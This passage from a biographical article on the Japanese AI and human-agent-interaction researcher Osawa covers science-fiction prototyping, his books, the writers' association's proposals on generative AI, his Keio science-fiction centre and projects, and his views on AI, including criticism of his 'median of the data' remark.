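While the map classifies existing stories, in science-fiction prototyping people write new ones about a possible future to find present-day problems, choices and product ideas. Osawa contrasts this with forecasting, in which a company tries to identify future challenges from its current situation. Prototyping uses backcasting, which starts from an imagined future and works back to the steps that would lead to it.

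In the version that Keio University describes, science-fiction writers meet people from a company or another interested group. Together they imagine a future, develop a story set in it, and then work backwards to how the present could lead there. A maker of care robots, for instance, might begin with a story about an old man in 2050 whose robot refuses to hide his fall from his daughter. The team would then ask who gave the robot that rule, what the law required and which design decisions had to come first. To write the story, the participants have to decide how the product behaves when its users want different things, which a sales forecast could easily miss.

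Microsoft's free anthology *Future Visions* is a documented case of the storytelling part of backcasting. The company commissioned several science-fiction writers to write short stories based on technology from its laboratories. Osawa and colleagues cite the anthology as an example of fiction that helps people understand future technologies. They do not report that Microsoft worked back from the stories to a plan, so it is not a full example of backcasting.

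Osawa and his colleagues have studied the method in three ways. The most direct was to analyse what participants said in workshops that used creative writing, in a December 2023 paper by Tomoya Minegishi, Osawa, Miyamoto and two others. Keio University lists the paper with a subtitle on the importance of divergence, or producing many different ideas, and of the procedure for discussion. This suggests that workshop organisers need to do more than invite a novelist, though lively and varied discussion can still lead to a poor plan.

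Also in 2023, Miwa Nishinaka, Osawa, Miyamoto and four others compared prototyping with roadmapping, a more conventional method in which planners set out the steps towards a goal along a timeline. The comparison is appropriate because a company that does not write stories will usually plan in some other way. However, they aimed to develop a framework for knowledge management, not to show that one method produces better products or decisions.

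The third approach was to measure how stories affect readers. In 2022 Yuki Namba, Osawa and five others presented a scale for the experience of reading science fiction, covering comprehension, immersion and speculation. KAKEN lists both this work and the roadmapping comparison. Such a scale could help distinguish stories that are merely absorbing from those that make readers think about what might happen, but it cannot measure the quality of their thinking.

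This work offers ways to improve and study the workshops, but it is weak evidence that companies benefit from them. A stronger test would randomly assign similar teams to prototyping or roadmapping and have judges rate the plans without knowing which method produced them. It could still take years to learn whether the better-rated plans had anticipated real problems.

Osawa told Keio University that evaluation is difficult because it is hard to choose a standard for what counts as "acceptable" or "human-like", and because results vary greatly from person to person. He still argues that "If even one person in ten can be saved, it should be done." This is a fair reason not to dismiss a method just because its average effect is small, but someone still has to establish that the method helped that one person and did not leave the other nine worse off.

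### The books

Hayakawa published *SF Prototyping: A New Strategy for Generating Innovation from SF* (title translated) in June 2021. Both Keio University and researchmap list Osawa as an author, alongside Miyamoto and Namba. *SF Thinking*, a guide to thinking about the future of one's business and oneself, came out that August. Its authors were Fujimoto, Miyamoto and Sekine, and researchmap credits Osawa only as supervisor.

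In April 2024, Hayakawa published *100 Works of SF That Gave Rise to AI*, which Osawa supervised and edited and produced with Dohjin Miyamoto and Yuto Miyamoto. The title makes a strong causal claim. The 2022 study had collected some evidence of science fiction's influence. iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, took its name from Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, and the computer scientist Jun Rekimoto named his remote-presence system JackIn after a phrase in William Gibson's *Neuromancer*. The engineer Masahiko Inami said that the camouflage in *Ghost in the Shell* had influenced his work on making objects look transparent. These examples show that fiction has given researchers names and sometimes goals, but they do not show that AI would have developed differently without it.

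### President of the writers' association

Osawa joined the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan in 2019, became a director in 2020 and served as president from 2022 to 2024. Hoshi and Kanbayashi, whose stories he had used as examples in his study of fictional AI, had both been president before him.

ChatGPT appeared soon after he took office, and on 14 October 2023 the association published proposals on generative AI. According to a summary on the Japanese wiki site atwiki, the association welcomed AI as an aid to creative work, as long as it did not infringe people's rights. It also wanted to protect people's right to build and use AI and enjoy what it produces. Its main technical objection was that developers could not show how particular training data had contributed to a given output, so a user might unknowingly infringe someone's copyright.

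The association also challenged a broad reading of Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, which allows some copying for AI training without permission. It argued that developers still need consent if their purpose includes enjoying the creative expression in a work, or if the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Until developers solved these problems, it wanted people to use generative AI more cautiously than earlier creative tools and to check for infringement before publishing. It asked AI service companies to help protect authors' rights and dignity, and warned governments that businesses might train AI on unpublished work or use the technology as an excuse to offer authors worse contracts.

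In July 2023 the Authors Guild in the United States had made a simpler demand, that AI companies get authors' permission and pay them for using their work. The Japanese proposals put more weight on fixing the technology, and included a call for researchers to find a fundamental solution to its limits. That emphasis suits an association led by an AI researcher, but the proposals were a collective statement, so it is unclear from them which parts Osawa wrote or favoured. His term ended in 2024, the year Keio opened the science-fiction centre he leads.

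## Keio since 2022: research group, posts and views on AI

Osawa returned to Keio as an associate professor in April 2022 and became a professor of industrial and systems engineering in April 2026. Keio's English staff page lists the new title, but the university's Japanese database still lists the old one. He also still held an associate professorship at Tsukuba in October 2025, according to Keio's bulletin.

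In January 2024 he became director of Keio's new science-fiction centre, and in April head of the Imagination and Social Intelligence AI Unit at its Generative AI Lab. In July he began chairing the editorial committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, which in effect made him editor-in-chief of its journal. Keio's database lists this last post as ongoing, but the entry may be out of date, since the database also lists him as the current president of the science-fiction writers' association, a post he left in 2024.

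Osawa was one of the general chairs of the 13th International Conference on Human-Agent Interaction (HAI 2025), held at Keio's Hiyoshi campus in November 2025. He had been a programme chair in 2020 and 2021. Earlier meetings were held in countries such as Spain, South Korea, New Zealand and Sweden.

### The research group

Osawa (2025), in *Human-Agent Interaction and Imagination Expanding Society*, describes his laboratory's aim as extending what a society can do, just as engineers working on human augmentation extend what one person can do, such as carrying a heavier load. A social agent might help people learn by competing with them or by letting them teach it. The group builds such agents from sensors, motors and software, and runs experiments on how people respond to them. Before a system is built, the group also uses science-fiction prototyping to consider ethical problems and the needs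 of vulnerable people.

The group continues Osawa's earlier work on anthropomorphism, social intelligence and science fiction. In recent work listed in NII's grant database, Furusawa and Osawa proposed a robot that taps people as a form of touch care, Endo and Osawa built a Hanabi player that interprets its partner's thinking time and expresses its own, and Minegishi and Osawa proposed an on-screen agent that livens up a discussion by suggesting ideas.

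In *From Artificial Agent Research to Narrative Application Research* (2024), Osawa argues that HAI designers shape a fiction in the user's mind. Someone designing a pet robot's emotions, for instance, focuses on how people perceive them, not on what the robot "feels". He admits that, put bluntly, this is research into deception.

His example is Primo Puel, a stuffed toy that Bandai released in 1999. It had touch sensors and a stock of phrases, and was hardly advanced AI. Bandai gave it a backstory: it was an alien from a small star who had come to comfort people. It sold over a million units, mainly to middle-aged and older women, and some care facilities used it. Those sales show that a simple machine can win people's affection, but nobody can tell how much the backstory contributed without comparing the toy to a version that had none.

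Osawa told Keio University that fourth-year undergraduates often have no clear idea what to study, so he gives them a plan or places them in a group with older students. They choose among several groups after talking to the group's leader. From the master's course onwards, students decide for themselves, and he advises them to keep in mind the social side of their topic, the agent and the interaction.

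### The science-fiction centre

According to Osawa, the Science Fiction Research and Development/Implementation Center was the first university research centre in Japan with science fiction in its name. He was following examples abroad, including centres at Arizona State University, the University of California San Diego and China's Southern University of Science and Technology. He also presents it as continuing the novelist Sakyo Komatsu's attempt to found an academic field of science-fiction studies.

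The centre began as a start-up project in January 2024, and its full term runs from April 2025 to March 2030. Keio University's *Science Fiction R&D Center* (2026) lists four goals for it: to study how stories work, develop technology that supports creativity, spread the use of science-fiction prototyping, and produce intellectual property, publications and events. Its six groups cover literature, cognitive science, AI, management, science communication and art. Susumu Niijima, a specialist in French literature who works on Jules Verne, leads the literature group.

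Osawa thinks no other centre brings together such a variety of disciplines. He contrasts it with science-fiction research in the United States, much of which concerns business, and in China, where he sees more work on psychology and the brain. He also credits Keio's status as a private university, which he says lets it take a chance on subjects the government has not asked for.

### Imagination for a posthuman society

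The centre's largest known project is "Imagination studies for posthuman society", which runs from July 2024 to March 2030. "Posthuman" here refers to a future in which technology has extended people's abilities and changed their values. The Japan Society for the Promotion of Science puts the total funding at 88.66 million yen. Under Osawa's research plan, about 63% of the direct costs go to wages and fees.

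The plan is to examine what human imagination should be like in a society that people share with machines. Six groups, closely matching the centre's own, plan to review literature, collect case studies, run workshops and conduct experiments on how AI writing tools affect creativity. Osawa leads the informatics group, which studies how people write with generative AI and how to judge the quality of the results. Sachiko Kiyokawa's educational psychology group studies how children develop imagination, and Ai Hasegawa's art group asks what people might find beautiful in a posthuman society.

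| Fiscal year (from April) | Main work planned |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Preparation for the Setouchi art festival; a fiction contest in which AI helps to review entries |
| 2025 | Setouchi workshops in Japanese and English, where residents and visitors write a story about an island's future |
| 2026 | Workshops at Miraikan, a science museum in Tokyo, including a programme for children |
| 2027 | An international science-fiction symposium, with guests from the United States and China |
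| 2028 | A free guidebook and online courses |
| 2029 | A closing symposium to propose "imagination studies" as a discipline |

The 2027 symposium would be the third in a series that Komatsu started in 1970, when he brought together writers from both sides of the Cold War. Osawa's team hopes to do something similar for the United States and China.

Some of the planned measurements suit the question better than others. For the Setouchi workshops, the team intends to analyse what participants produce. It also plans to count views and ask whether visitors were satisfied, but a workshop can be enjoyable without making anyone more imaginative. At Miraikan, the team plans to measure changes in people's interest in science and their ability to imagine the future, which is more relevant. Even a good experiment could show only how AI affects imagination, not what imagination *should* be like. That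 is a question about values, so the project's answer will depend heavily on its philosophers and literary scholars.

### AI, fiction and shared avatars

Two other projects began in 2023. The Toyota Foundation funded "Artificial intelligence and the science of fiction" (title translated) from February 2023 to January 2026, under a programme on how advanced technology and society can develop together. Keio's database lists Osawa as the project's leader but includes no method or findings.

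The other project ran from April 2023 to March 2026 and explored a society with cybernetic avatars. These are bodies, such as robots or on-screen characters, that people operate remotely. The project used design fiction, a method of imagining products and scenes from a possible future to consider how people would live with them. The Japan Science and Technology Agency funded the work under its Moonshot programme, whose first goal is to free people from the limits of body, brain, space and time by 2050.

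Experiments can also test how using an avatar affects people's sense of agency, the feeling they normally have that they are causing their own actions. If two people steer the same robot arm, its movement may match neither person's intention, and each may feel that the other is in control.

In a 2023 study, Taichi Sono and Osawa examined how dividing a restricted task among several people affected their sense of agency when the collaboration succeeded. The study won a best-presentation award at the ISIS 2023 conference, as did their proposed guidelines for merging several people's control of an avatar. Keio's entry for the award does not give the size or direction of the effect, so it does not show whether sharing a body weakens the feeling of control. The study's focus on success also leaves out failure, which matters because people may claim a movement as their own when it works and blame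 their partner when it does not.

In another 2023 paper, Sono and Osawa studied social pressure in a jointly operated "fusion avatar", including whether people held back from communicating with each other. This matters for design because operators who are too polite to object could go along with a movement neither of them wanted.

### Less clever agents, dementia care and politics

In the Japanese bulletin, Osawa expresses his preference for agents that need people's help more colourfully, saying that a slightly *manuke*, or dopey, agent is about right. Two other Japanese researchers have explored similar ideas. Fumihide Tanaka proposed robots that children learn from by teaching them, and Michio Okada developed "weak robots", whose helplessness prompts people to act.

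The idea suits a classroom better than a hospital, where patients want the most competent help they can get. It also becomes harder to apply honestly as AI improves, because a designer who puts a modern language model into a teachable robot may have to conceal its abilities. Osawa is open about the element of deception in HAI, but a child who explains fractions to a machine that can already do them might reasonably feel cheated.

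Osawa bases his view of dementia care on dignity. In the Keio University profile of May 2026, he suggests that AI could look after an elderly person with dementia when their behaviour is unsettled, so that they can see family and friends when they are calm and most like themselves.

Osawa himself raises the main objection, that a society should also accept people in their weakened states. His proposal could protect someone's dignity or simply hide their illness from those who find it upsetting. It also has a practical difficulty, because a frightened person may want a familiar face more than ever. Much would depend on who decides when the machine takes over and whether the person agreed to this while they still could.

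He concludes that technology alone cannot settle such conflicts and that everyone has to discuss which future is best. He therefore thinks engineers should not avoid arguments about politics and the design of society. An engineer who builds the care robot has to choose a rule for when it calls the family, and avoiding the argument would only mean choosing without discussion.

### The median of the data

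In the same profile, Osawa says that the answers of large AI systems are "like the median of the data" and in principle do not make a particular person happy. The systems learn from what huge numbers of people have written, but happiness depends on the individual.

This is too strong as a description of how language models work. A model estimates which words are likely to come next given the text so far, including whatever the user has typed. A nurse with two children and a retired engineer can ask the same question about moving abroad and get different advice if they mention their circumstances. A personalised system can also draw on earlier conversations. Osawa's own research depends on this sort of adaptation being possible, since he wants agents that predict what their users will do and game programs that suit their partner's personality.

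AI's research results also count against the claim. In 2026 AI systems found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades, and a proof nobody has written before cannot be the median of existing ones. Osawa accepts that science is changing. The profile describes a shift towards AI that poses questions, runs experiments and derives theories by itself, perhaps doing in days what takes a person a year. Osawa responds that people will need to imagine futures that do not simply extend past data, but AI that derives new theories does not simply extend past data either.

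His point is more convincing if narrowed to the claim that people still have to decide what they want from their lives, even if AI gives excellent advice about how to get it. Mathematicians can check a proof, but there is no comparable check on whether someone should give up a career to look after a parent. A personalised system might also learn which answers please its user, and these could differ from the ones that would be good for them.

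Osawa wrote about happiness again in a June 2026 review of Greg Egan's story collection *Reasons to Be Cheerful* for the business site Toyo Keizai Online. In the title story, a brain tumour makes a man constantly happy, and he later gains a "dial" for adjusting his emotions. The review's headline refers to the essential happiness of being able to choose. The story poses a harder problem than the remark about medians, because a man who can choose what will make him happy cannot use his happiness to tell whether he chose well.

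### Ted Chiang's criticism of AI

Osawa reviewed *Exhalation*, a story collection by the American writer Ted Chiang, for the same site in September 2026. In the first part, *全自動ナニー､ライフログツール*, Osawa (2026) introduces Chiang as a severe critic of AI. He reports that Chiang is wary of large companies that advertise AI as if it were conscious, and regards current generative AI as no more than an imperfect copy of the internet.

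Osawa comments that Chiang describes the situation analytically and draws on advanced knowledge. He is praising Chiang's reasoning without necessarily accepting his conclusion. Chiang's "imperfect copy" resembles Osawa's remark about the median, since both treat AI as derivative. However, Chiang objects to what gets lost in copying, while Osawa objects to what a typical answer leaves out for a particular person.

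The review focuses on three stories about technology and raising children. In one, a 19th-century scientist invents a mechanical nanny after learning that a human nanny has abused his son. A customer modifies the machine, it breaks down and a child dies. In another, a former zookeeper trains virtual creatures that a company sells as pets. As the creatures grow cleverer, sales fall and the company goes bankrupt. The second part of the review is headlined *AI技術が発達しても試行錯誤するのは人間だ* (2026), meaning that even as AI advances, it is still humans who go through trial and error. That fits Osawa's other views, though an editor may have written the headline.

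He has been less consistent about whether AI could take over the work of imagining the future. In Huawei's interview *AI will inspire sci-fi writers, not replace them*, from his time as president of the writers' association, he took the position stated in the title. In 2025 he told Keio that one challenge was to find out how machines could support or even replace activities such as science-fiction prototyping. He may have meant only corporate workshops, but a machine that could run one well would do much of what he values in novelists.

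### Catastrophe, alignment and regulation

The 2026 profile includes no date from Osawa for when AI might overtake human intelligence. He says that something extraordinary in human history is happening and that for a long time nobody has known what the next three months will bring. The profile describes his vision of AI that helps people live as individuals and does not rule them, but this is more a hope than an estimate of the danger.

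In his 2024 essay, Osawa lists language models aimed at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, alongside COVID-19 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine as examples of uncertain and catastrophic situations. He warns that if people consider only the technical side of AI, progress could speed up and leave human values behind. He recommends getting better at examining different possibilities, since he doubts that anyone can predict which one will happen. This would help a government prepare for several outcomes, but an AI company could not use it to determine whether a particular system is safe to release.

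He also has one known link to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. According to his research plan for 2024, the science-fiction centre would supervise a contest for scenarios of a future society with superintelligence. The AI Alignment Network, a Japanese association, organised the contest. Takahashi (2024) lists it among the network's activities and names the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence as its partner. Osawa said he was interested in how science-fiction methods contribute to such scenarios, so his involvement does not show how likely he thinks a disaster is.

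A limited search found no statement in which Osawa estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe, assesses an alignment method or states his own position on regulating AI, as distinct from the writers' association's proposals. He may have done so elsewhere, particularly in Japanese.
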